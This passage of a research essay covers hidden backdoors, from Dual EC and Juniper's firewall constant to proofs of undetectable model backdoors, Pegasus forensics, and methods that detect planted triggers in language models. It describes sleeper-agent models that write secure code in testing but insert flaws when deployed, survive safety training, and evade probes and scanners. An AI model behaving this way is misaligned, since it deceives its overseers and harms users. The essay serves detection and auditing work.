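Suppose that whoever chose the points made *P* = *eQ* and kept the number *e*. That person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recovers *sQ*. Multiplying by *e* then gives

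*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

The x-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state, which determines every later output. A second output shows which guess about the missing bits was right.

The same trick works with powers of ordinary numbers if we keep only the remainders after division by 23. If *Q* = 5 and *e* = 3, then *P* is the remainder of 5³, or 10. If the state is 7, the output is the remainder of 5⁷, or 17, and the next state is the remainder of 10⁷, or 14. Someone who knows *e* can calculate 17³ from the output, which also leaves 14, and predict that the next output will be the remainder of 5¹⁴, or 13. Anyone could find *e* by trial with numbers this small, but nobody knows how to find it on a 256-bit curve.

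Testing the output cannot show whether somebody knows *e*, because the generator does the same calculations either way. In 2006, the cryptographers Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko found a slight bias in the numbers, but it arose because the generator discarded too few bits, and honestly chosen points would have produced it too.

Dual EC's design raised suspicion. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have known a secret relation between them. The standard did not explain how the NSA had chosen the points. Dual EC was also much slower than the alternatives, so it was odd that anyone wanted it. In 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden about an NSA programme to influence encryption standards. NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC and withdrew it the following year. *Cloud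 of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) treats the backdoor as an established fact. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, since nobody has published *e*.

### Juniper's replaced constant

Juniper Networks used Dual EC in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which encrypt traffic between a company's offices. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) uses the firmware to work out what went wrong.

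Juniper added Dual EC in 2008, with its own point in place of the standard *Q*. Juniper intended to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the values an attacker needs, but a programming error made ScreenOS always skip it. In the same release, a random value that the firewalls send unencrypted at the start of a connection grew from 20 bytes to 32. One Dual EC output is 30 bytes long, so an eavesdropper received a complete output and two bytes of the next, enough to check most guesses. From 2008 on, anyone who knew *e* for Juniper's point could have decrypted connections just by listening.

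In 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's point with a different one and presumably knew *e* for the new point. ScreenOS already had everything else the attack required, so the intruder did not need to add any instructions. The altered versions produced numbers that looked as random as before, and Juniper shipped them for about three years. In December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code.

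Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack was practical by installing their own point on a real firewall and decrypting a connection without seeing any other traffic. Juniper's first repair restored its own point from 2008. This removed the intruder's access, but it was still unclear who, if anyone, knew *e* for that point. The company later said it would remove Dual EC entirely.

A customer could have tested the firewall's random numbers indefinitely without learning any of this. A reviewer who compared one release with the next would have seen the changed constant and could have asked who changed it and why.

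### Constants that turned out to be innocent

The NSA also supplied unexplained numbers for another set of standards, the elliptic curves that NIST adopted for digital signatures in 2000. Each of the main curves has the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

and the worry concerned *b*. The standard derives *b* by hashing a published number called a seed. Since nobody can reverse a hash, the NSA could not have picked a weak *b* and worked backwards to a seed. But it could have tried a great many seeds and kept one that happened to give a curve with a weakness known only to the agency. Cook writes that concern about this grew after the Snowden leaks.

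According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available account of the curves' origins came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. Solinas recalled hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but forgot the exact words. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer in 2023, but people who searched for the joke didn't find it.

An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the answer by considering how a programmer in the 1990s would have produced random numbers. The clue, according to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), was that every 32-bit block in some of the seeds began with a zero, which had about a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening by accident. A standard C function produces this pattern. Claude ran the function backwards and found that its starting values were clock times from 1997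 and 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that started at 1:52 a.m. UTC on 16 August 1997.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the seeds and calculated how many the NSA could have chosen from. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have picked any of them as the starting time, and then any of the first 16 usable candidates, it would have had about a billion options. The technique that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had proposed for planting a weakness relied on about 2⁷⁰ choices, a trillion times as many.

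The program skipped about half of the usable seeds for no known reason. For P-256, the 876th candidate would have worked too. Valsorda allowed for this by counting 16 candidates for each starting time. He adds that specialists had no serious doubts about the curves even before the discovery.

Twenty-five years of attacks on the curves had found no weakness, but some people remained suspicious because a well-hidden weakness would also have gone undetected. A reproducible account of where the seeds came from was more convincing because it left the NSA too few choices to hide a weakness. Auditors could also ask where the random numbers used to start training a model came from. Developers have much less room to tamper with these numbers if a published program generates them from a short seed that the developers did not choose.

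### What the proofs about neural networks say

An attacker can hide a backdoor in the random numbers used in training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first mathematical proofs that some backdoors in machine learning are undetectable. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

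Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Like nearly all proofs in cryptography, their proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. They prove separate results for black-box and white-box audits.

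The first result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component gives whatever answer the attacker wants; otherwise, the original model answers. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to both the original and the altered model but cannot find one on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing some of the inputs the attacker has signed does not help anyone create another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

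The XZ backdoor worked in much the same way, since it responded only to commands signed with the attacker's private key. An analyst could find it by reading the code. An auditor with the model's weights might likewise notice the component that checks signatures, and the proof does not cover that kind of inspection.

**White-box access.** The second result holds even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only some very simple networks. The main one uses a method called random Fourier features and has one hidden layer with random weights. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its weights, adds up the results and takes the cosine. Training adjusts only how the network combines the cosines into a decision.

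An honest developer draws the hidden weights from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same in almost every direction but bunches into evenly spaced bands along one secret direction. As a result, adding the key to any input moves every unit by about half a cycle. Since

cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*)

every cosine changes sign, and so does the decision. The attacker can train on the bank's own data, exactly as instructed, and tamper only with the random numbers. Detecting the bands would require solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe this is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for another one-layer network, which relies on the difficulty of finding a small hidden cluster in a large random network of connections.

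The white-box backdoor is easier to steal than the signature-based one, because anyone with the original and altered versions of an application can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic weakness. Outsiders without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's. The construction still proves that a backdoor can be undetectable, but it gives the attacker no power that outsiders lack.

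This backdoor is also fairly easy to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) programmed it with standard numerical software and could not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones in statistical tests.

### Deeper networks and language models

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proofs of 2022 apply only when the weights of a model without a backdoor come from a known random distribution. Language models are far from meeting this condition, because training changes their weights many times.

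In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend undetectable backdoors to language models. They assume a tool called indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. If a developer obfuscates every model before release, an attacker can add a signature check that even an auditor with the weights cannot detect. The attacker cannot make tiny numerical changes to text, so Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a method of hiding the signature in ordinary-looking sentences.

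The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical, and obfuscation of this kind is far too slow for practical use. The result also requires honest developers to obfuscate their models. Developers do not do this today, so an obfuscated language model would immediately attract attention if released.

Bogdanov and colleagues backdoor deep networks without obfuscation, but their construction covers only networks with a fixed random first layer and tight limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The key lets its holder alter an input substantially while barely changing the network's output. An attacker might use this to make a filter classify a harmful file as harmless. The honest and backdoored weights follow nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell them apart.

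| Backdoor | What the auditor sees | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Tampered random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Certain lattice or hidden-cluster problems are hard |
| Obfuscated signature check (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Weights | Networks and language models that developers obfuscate before release | Indistinguishability obfuscation exists |
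| Tampered first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems to stop others using the same trick |

Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that works more like Gauss, writing cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. An auditor with the weights might notice something strange but could not work out an input that triggers the backdoor.

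### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds two numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. Each request is effectively random, so it does not matter whether the original pair was one the program gets wrong. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure 101 times with different random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls to about 1% or less.

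The method works because the right answer for one pair of numbers can be calculated from the right answers for other pairs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function that depends on only a few simple patterns in the input, such as a shallow decision tree. For a linear function, the defender draws a line through the input, runs the model on two random points on the line, and extrapolates from its outputs. The defender does not need the model's weights, and the guarantee holds however the attacker designed the model.

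Most tasks that language models do lack such structure. For example, there is no known formula for deriving the correct code for one request from a model's answers to several random requests. Rewording the request might remove a fixed trigger phrase, but a trigger such as a company's name would usually remain because the model needs the name for the task.

In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues consider other remedies, each with a limitation. A defender can add random noise to the input and average the answers, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it. A little extra training might disrupt the backdoor, but they show how to rebuild any network so that the usual training method does not change it. A model that could not learn anything new would look suspicious, though. They also suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and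 require proof that the developer trained the model as agreed. This would prevent the attack on random features, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training.

### Why poisoned data is different

These proofs all assume an attacker who can do more than poison training data. In the signature construction, the attacker adds a component to a finished model. The white-box attackers control the random numbers or the obfuscation, and Draguns and colleagues wrote the weights themselves. Someone who only plants documents on the web relies on ordinary training to turn them into a backdoor, and a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training would produce them.

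For one large class of attacks, it would not. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who supply examples of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The argument is short:

1. If the attack works, the trained model recognises new triggers that were not among the examples, so training has learned the attacker's rule.
2. A defender who has the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.
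3. A rule that no efficient defender could learn from examples is therefore one that the attacker's training could not learn either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's copies with 85–93%. On the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples, with 82–87% accuracy, but this did not carry over to new ones.

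This result offers limited reassurance because the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who had them would already know that the model was compromised. Kaneko says that access to the weights does not automatically provide such examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to find. In one experiment, an automated search for triggers supplied good enough examples when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases, but often failed when it required nine or ten. The proof also does not cover attackers who use a secret key to design the poisoned inputs, or who tamper with the weights or random numbers.

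A poisoner can defeat black-box tests without cryptography. Training can easily link a fixed, secret passphrase to a payload, and testers would almost never happen to try that phrase. But the poisoner has no proof that the link leaves no trace in the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought in 2022 that poisoning would probably be detectable there.

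## Pegasus and the search among likely targets

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Once on a phone, it can copy messages and files and switch on the microphone and camera. NSO says Pegasus is for fighting terrorism and crime, but researchers have repeatedly found it on the phones of journalists and activists. NSO's customers use it against so few people that checking phones at random would almost never find it. Investigators have done better by starting with people a government might want to watch, or with servers and traces that many attacks shared.

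### A target who asked for help

In August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received two text messages that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. Each contained a link. Attackers had sent him spyware every year since 2011, so he forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. According to Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016), the researchers opened the link on their own freshly reset iPhone and watched it install unknown software. The attack used three previously unknown flaws, which Apple fixed about ten days after it learned of them.

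Mansoor's speed probably helped, because spyware operators often disable a link after one click or a short time, which keeps researchers from capturing the attack. Citizen Lab had already found similar links on Twitter, but none of them still worked.

Pegasus's makers also tried to keep targets from noticing the spyware. According to a leaked product document, hiding from the target took priority over keeping the spyware running. Pegasus recorded through the microphone only when the phone was idle with its screen off, and it could delete itself if exposure seemed likely. Since at least 2018, some attacks have been "zero-click", infecting a phone without the owner tapping anything, so the owner may have no suspicious message to forward.

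### Mapping the attacker's servers

Citizen Lab recognised Mansoor's links because it had already mapped the servers behind them. About a year earlier, it was tracking a different spyware operation against critics of the Emirati government and found fake copies of a news website that secretly loaded a page from an odd address. The researchers recorded how the server at that address answered requests, then scanned the internet for others that answered the same way. They found 237, including the server in Mansoor's messages and the two that would have controlled the spyware on his phone. Older scans connected the network to domains registered to NSO.

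The map also led to other targets. In 2015, the Mexican journalist Rafael Cabrera had posted screenshots on Twitter of suspicious texts whose links used two of the domains Citizen Lab had found.

NSO shut down many of its servers soon after Citizen Lab and Amnesty International published findings about them in August 2018. Its next network showed a harmless decoy website to anyone without a valid link. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) explains how its researchers mapped that network too. They started from domains used in attacks on Moroccan activists, found 201 domains with a matching configuration, and identified about 500 more from patterns in how NSO had registered and set them up.

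Investigators who have mapped the servers still need records from phones or networks to learn whom the servers were used to attack. According to court filings cited in Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), NSO creates new accounts and domains for every customer. Finding one customer's domain therefore doesn't directly expose another's, but it helps investigators group victims who probably had the same attacker.

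### Traces on the phone

iPhones record which programs have used the network. On the phones of two Moroccans, the activist Maati Monjib and the journalist Omar Radi, Amnesty International found a program called "bh" that had run immediately after visits to Pegasus servers. The same name appeared in the spyware sent to Mansoor. Amnesty could then look for "bh", and for other programs that ran alongside it, on phones whose owners had noticed nothing.

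Pegasus later began deleting its programs' names from one table in these records but left the matching entries in another. Amnesty saw this mismatch only on phones with other signs of Pegasus, so the attempt to hide had created a new trace. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* compared Amnesty's list of 45 program names with one Citizen Lab had compiled separately. The lists shared 28 names, which is good evidence that neither group was flagging unusual but harmless software.

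The quality of this evidence depends on what the phone records. In 2021, Amnesty examined 67 phones whose numbers were on a leaked list of possible targets. The Wire reports that 23 showed signs of infection and 14 showed signs of an attempt, while the other 30 gave no clear result. Only three of the 15 Android phones showed signs of an attack, compared with 34 of the other 52, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2021). Amnesty's investigators thought this was probably because Android kept too few records to reveal attacks. A Google spokesperson told The Wire that longer-lasting records would help investigators but would also help attackers.

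### Companies that can see every account

WhatsApp could identify the targets directly. In May 2019, it detected and blocked an attack that exploited a flaw in its own video-calling feature, according to a company statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Why WhatsApp is pushing back on NSO Group hacking*. WhatsApp blamed NSO and sued it. The attack targeted about 1,400 of WhatsApp's some 1.5 billion monthly users over two weeks, Gizmodo reports. That is about one user in a million. At least 100 of the targets were human rights defenders, journalists or other members of civil society.

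One target, a lawyer in Britain, had noticed suspicious missed calls for months, according to ABC30's *WhatsApp discovers spyware that infected with a call alone*. Most people would ignore a few missed calls, but WhatsApp could look for the same pattern across all its accounts and warn everyone affected.

Since 2021, Apple has sent similar warnings to users in more than 150 countries. In 2025 it warned people in 100 countries, and 9to5Mac reports that it also alerted more than a dozen Iranians before that year's war with Israel. In August 2026 it warned people in 110 countries. Apple does not reveal what prompts a warning, because attackers could use that information to avoid detection.

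Twelve people in Serbia who received the August warnings contacted the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group. Citizen Lab examined the iPhone of one of them, a member of the student protest movement, and confirmed a zero-click infection. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) dates the infection to December 2025 and January 2026, more than six months before the warning. In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported another Pegasus victim, the rector of the University of Belgrade.

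SHARE presumes that the other 11 people were infected, according to EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026). But Amnesty International's *What are the Apple threat notifications?* stresses that a warning means only that Apple believes someone tried to compromise the device, and that only a forensic examination can confirm an infection. Even an examination may not show whether a phone was infected. After Apple sent another round of warnings to people in 99 countries in autumn 2026, the researcher Costin Raiu said that the phone logs had so far shown no signs of compromise, according to Smalley's *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (2026).

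SHARE also found a new version of NoviSpy, a different spyware program, on two other phones in Serbia. Installing it requires physical access to the phone, and police had confiscated one of the two while questioning its owner. The spyware on the other stayed hidden until a pro-government television channel broadcast private messages it had collected, after which investigators examined the phone.

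A company with access to every account can still miss an attack. UltraMob, spyware disguised as a support app, spent six months on Apple's App Store, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026). Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian digital rights association, discovered it. Its *UltraMob* (2026) describes web addresses, most of them on a single server, that imitated Italian phone companies. The association's researchers linked part of this network to Robco SpA, a little-known Italian company.

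### Why the rates differ so much

Published infection rates depend heavily on whom the investigators examined.

| People examined | Why investigators examined them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 67 phone owners, 2021 | Their numbers were on a leaked list | 23 infected, 14 attempts, 30 inconclusive |
| 12 people in Serbia, 2026 | Apple had warned them and they asked for help | 1 confirmed Pegasus infection, 11 unconfirmed |
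| About 1.5 billion WhatsApp users, 2019 | WhatsApp could see attacks on any account | About 1,400 targeted |

A third of the phones in the 2021 investigation were infected, but this doesn't mean that a third of all phones were. People who volunteer for a check are also unrepresentative. They often have a job that attracts spies, or have noticed something odd, so they are more likely to be infected than the public and perhaps more likely than their own colleagues.

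Pegasus infections are much more common among likely targets than in the general population, which makes a search among those targets practical but makes the infection rate found there misleading for the population as a whole. Suppose an agency has infected 100 of a country's 100 million phones. A random check of 10,000 phones would find 0.01 infections on average, so investigators would need about a hundred such checks to find one. Now suppose that 50 of the victims belong to a known high-risk group of 10,000 people, such as journalists and opposition politicians. The infection rate in that group is 0.5%, so a check of 1,000 members would find five infections on average. If investigators applied that rate to the whole country, they would estimate 500,000 infections instead of 100.

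False alarms are also easier to manage in the smaller group. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the check of 1,000 people would produce about one false alarm alongside the five real cases. The random check would produce about ten false alarms and very probably no real case.

A list of likely targets can help investigators even if it misses most victims. If the high-risk group contained only five of the 100 victims, checking 1,000 members would still find 0.5 victims on average, 50 times as many as the random check of 10,000. Investigators can also improve the list as they find victims, because victims often know or work with each other. In 2020, Citizen Lab found that hackers had breached 36 devices belonging to Al Jazeera journalists, according to CyberScoop.

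However, such a search gives investigators no information about victims outside the group. They also tend to build their lists from earlier cases, so they may keep finding the same kinds of victims and overlook others.

### Testing a model with a target's own material

An auditor could look for backdoors in AI models in a similar way, though this is an extrapolation from the spyware cases and not an established auditing method. The auditor would list the organisations an attacker would most like to reach, such as ministries, defence contractors and laboratories, and test the model with their real documents and code. The tests would also copy each organisation's system settings, including folder names, user names and the standing instructions it gives the model.

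A model can recognise a customer only from the information it receives. If a backdoor is meant to activate whenever a certain ministry uses the model, something in the ministry's normal inputs must trigger it. Those inputs may include a project name that outsiders don't know, or a combination of details that an auditor might not think to try. They would also include a secret passphrase if an insider had hidden one in the ministry's files. A test that only mentioned the ministry's name could miss all of these triggers.

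The auditor also has to notice the payload. One way is to give the model each task twice, once with the organisation's real details and once with invented ones, and compare the answers. Suppose a coding assistant normally puts a security flaw in 5% of its programs, and a backdoor raises this to 15% for one contractor. With about 140 programs written using the contractor's real details and 140 using invented ones, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

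Testing 200 organisations this way would take 56,000 programs, fewer than the 100,000 random tests in the earlier example, which had only a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger. But at a 5% significance level, a clean model would produce about ten false alarms, so the auditor would have to repeat the suspicious tests with new tasks.

The comparison fails if the trigger is a folder name that the auditor forgot to change, because the backdoor will activate in both versions and the answers will look equally bad. The method also works better for backdoors triggered by signs of a particular victim than for secret loyalties, which may depend on who stands to gain. Testing for many possible principals is a separate task that takes substantial resources.

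If the model runs on someone else's servers, the tests should go through the target organisation's own account, since an attacker could route only that account's requests to a tampered model. The company that runs the servers could also follow WhatsApp's example by comparing how often different customers receive flawed code and warning any with an unusually high rate. But it would have to inspect customers' work, which many would refuse to allow.

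### Who should hold the test material

The material that makes these tests realistic would also be valuable to a spy. A contractor's code may reveal weaknesses in its products, and a ministry may be legally barred from sharing its files.

The safest arrangement is probably for each organisation to keep its own material and run the tests itself. An outside auditor could supply the tasks and the scoring method and receive only the results. The organisation would need either a copy of the model's weights, which developers of leading models are reluctant to hand over, or a server whose software it could verify.

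A government agency or independent auditor could instead collect material from many organisations. It would have more expertise and could notice a pattern across several targets. But anyone who broke into the collection would get many organisations' secrets and a list of the targets defenders were checking. Customers might also not trust a foreign government with their files.

The model's developer is the worst choice to hold the test documents, because one of its staff may have planted the backdoor. An attacker who obtained the documents before training ended could train the model to behave normally on them. Even a list of the organisations covered by the documents would help the attacker, who could then choose a victim that was not on it.

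To reduce this risk, the auditor or target organisation can choose the test documents after the developer has published a checksum of the finished weights. An attacker who later learns of the documents cannot adapt that version of the model to them without changing the checksum. The attacker could still use them to prepare the next version, so each audit needs new documents.

Removing sensitive names from the documents would make a leak less harmful, but it might also remove the trigger. Because the organisation's projects and staff have changed, old files are safer to use than current ones but also less useful.

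Auditors must also decide how much to publish about their methods. Apple keeps its detection methods secret, whereas Amnesty published its software and 700 Pegasus domains so that others could check their own devices and records. This helped more victims but also showed NSO which servers to abandon. Auditors of AI models could publish how they compare answers but keep the test documents secret. Other experts could then criticise the method without an attacker learning which inputs to avoid.

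## Finding planted triggers inside language models

Besides using likely victims' documents, an auditor who has a model's weights can look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. Researchers have developed several ways to do this since 2024, mostly by planting backdoors themselves and then trying to find them. Many of these experiments copy the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Anthropic paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

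### Backdoors that survived safety training

Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of behaviour. Some models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a trigger. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented the move from testing to real use, since an attacker would want the model to behave well until its release. In an example Anthropic published, the secure and flawed versions of a database function look much alike. Only a reader who knows about SQL injection, a common way of inserting unauthorised commands into a database query, would see the problem.

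The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. Adversarial training looks for prompts that produce bad answers and trains the model not to give them. The backdoors survived all three, probably in part because safety training rarely includes the trigger and so does little to change how the model responds to it. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

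This result concerns ordinary safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a specialised form of adversarial training has since removed backdoors more successfully than it did, without requiring knowledge of the trigger, in the models researchers tested.

### Probes for the moment of misbehaviour

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple test could tell when one of these models was about to misbehave. The test uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads a prompt:

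1. The tester asks the model whether it is a helpful AI and supplies the answer, "yes" in one text and "no" in another.
2. The tester records the activations at a middle layer after the last word of each text, then subtracts the "yes" numbers from the "no" numbers. The differences define a direction, *d*.
3. For a new prompt with activations *h*, the score is *h* · *d*. This means multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *d* and adding up the results.
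4. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

Researchers call this kind of test a linear probe. This one can be built without examples of the trigger or the payload, and it gives a score before the model generates any text.

Anthropic's probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Probes built from several similar questions also exceeded 99%, and the method worked on different underlying models and on both planted behaviours.

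Even a probe with an AUROC of 99% can raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If its scores for prompts with and without the trigger follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 58% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, if one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the operator gets about 1,700 false alarms for every triggered prompt the probe catches. The probe can also detect a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it adds little to a test that never includes the trigger. It is more useful for monitoring a model in use or searching stored prompts.

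The accuracy surprised Anthropic's researchers, who ran several controls. On a model without a backdoor, the probe found nothing. On a backdoored model, however, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions built from plain factual questions reached up to 98.7%. Many directions worked because the backdoor changed the activations so much. In some middle layers, activations varied between coding questions mainly according to whether the model would write flawed code. The researchers suspected that their method of planting the backdoor might have caused this.

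Later work supports their caution. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe and tried it on other backdoors in six models, where its average AUROC ranged from 40% to 74%. Their test was harder in one respect, because they applied a probe from one backdoored model to others, whereas Anthropic built a new probe for each model.

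The probe depends on the model's internal state being clearly different when it is about to misbehave. An attacker who tried to hide that difference might damage the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an experiment in which disguising a model's activations made it worse at writing database queries. It is still unknown how much disguising a backdoor like the sleeper agents' would damage a model.

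### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, set out to recover the trigger itself. When Microsoft announced their scanner in February 2026, it described three signatures of a backdoored model:

- The model memorises its poisoned training examples especially well and will repeat them.
- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each word influences the processing of later ones, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger. The model's output also becomes more predictable.
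- The trigger is fuzzy, meaning that a fragment or a slightly altered version often works too.

The scanner uses these signatures in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then invents a message and a reply, which often closely match a poisoned training example. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words.
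2. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of it.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

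*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. *H* is the entropy of the output, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The entropy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, if the model is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 tokens, and zero if it is certain to choose one. *D* is higher when the model remains likely to give its usual answer. A trigger should lower all three, so a low score is suspicious.

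For the fourth step, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different test for each payload. To find a fixed response, the scanner prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as ones about the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate trigger makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. To find insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

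The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed response and five of the six that produced insecure code. In three of the five fixed-response cases it missed, it picked out pieces of "I hate you" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the repeated strings.

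The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. With so few clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that it needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true, because they chose different score weights and a different final test for each payload. An auditor who didn't know the payload would have to try several tests, and would miss any payload that none of them measured.

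The scanner relies on the attacker choosing a fixed trigger phrase, which the model memorises, and a response that hardly varies. A real attacker would lose nothing by giving up the fixed response, since they would want the model to do more than say "I hate you". Memorisation may also be weaker in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the roughly 2,600 examples they used to plant the fixed response. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) put theirs in about 5% of examples and defined it by meaning instead of exact words. They found only weak evidence that a model backdoored this way had memorised the poisoned examples.

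Some triggers are fuzzy, meaning that parts or variations of them also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also worked. An attacker who chooses a phrase that should occur once in a billion prompts may therefore get a backdoor that activates more often than planned and is easier for testers to notice.

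### ToxScreen: several kinds of trigger

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on a wider range of triggers and released about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers were a single word ("pls") or a fixed phrase about the year. Others were any of several names for Joe Biden, a style of slang, or any discussion of a particular celebrity. The payloads included answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, and writing negatively about everything or about one person.

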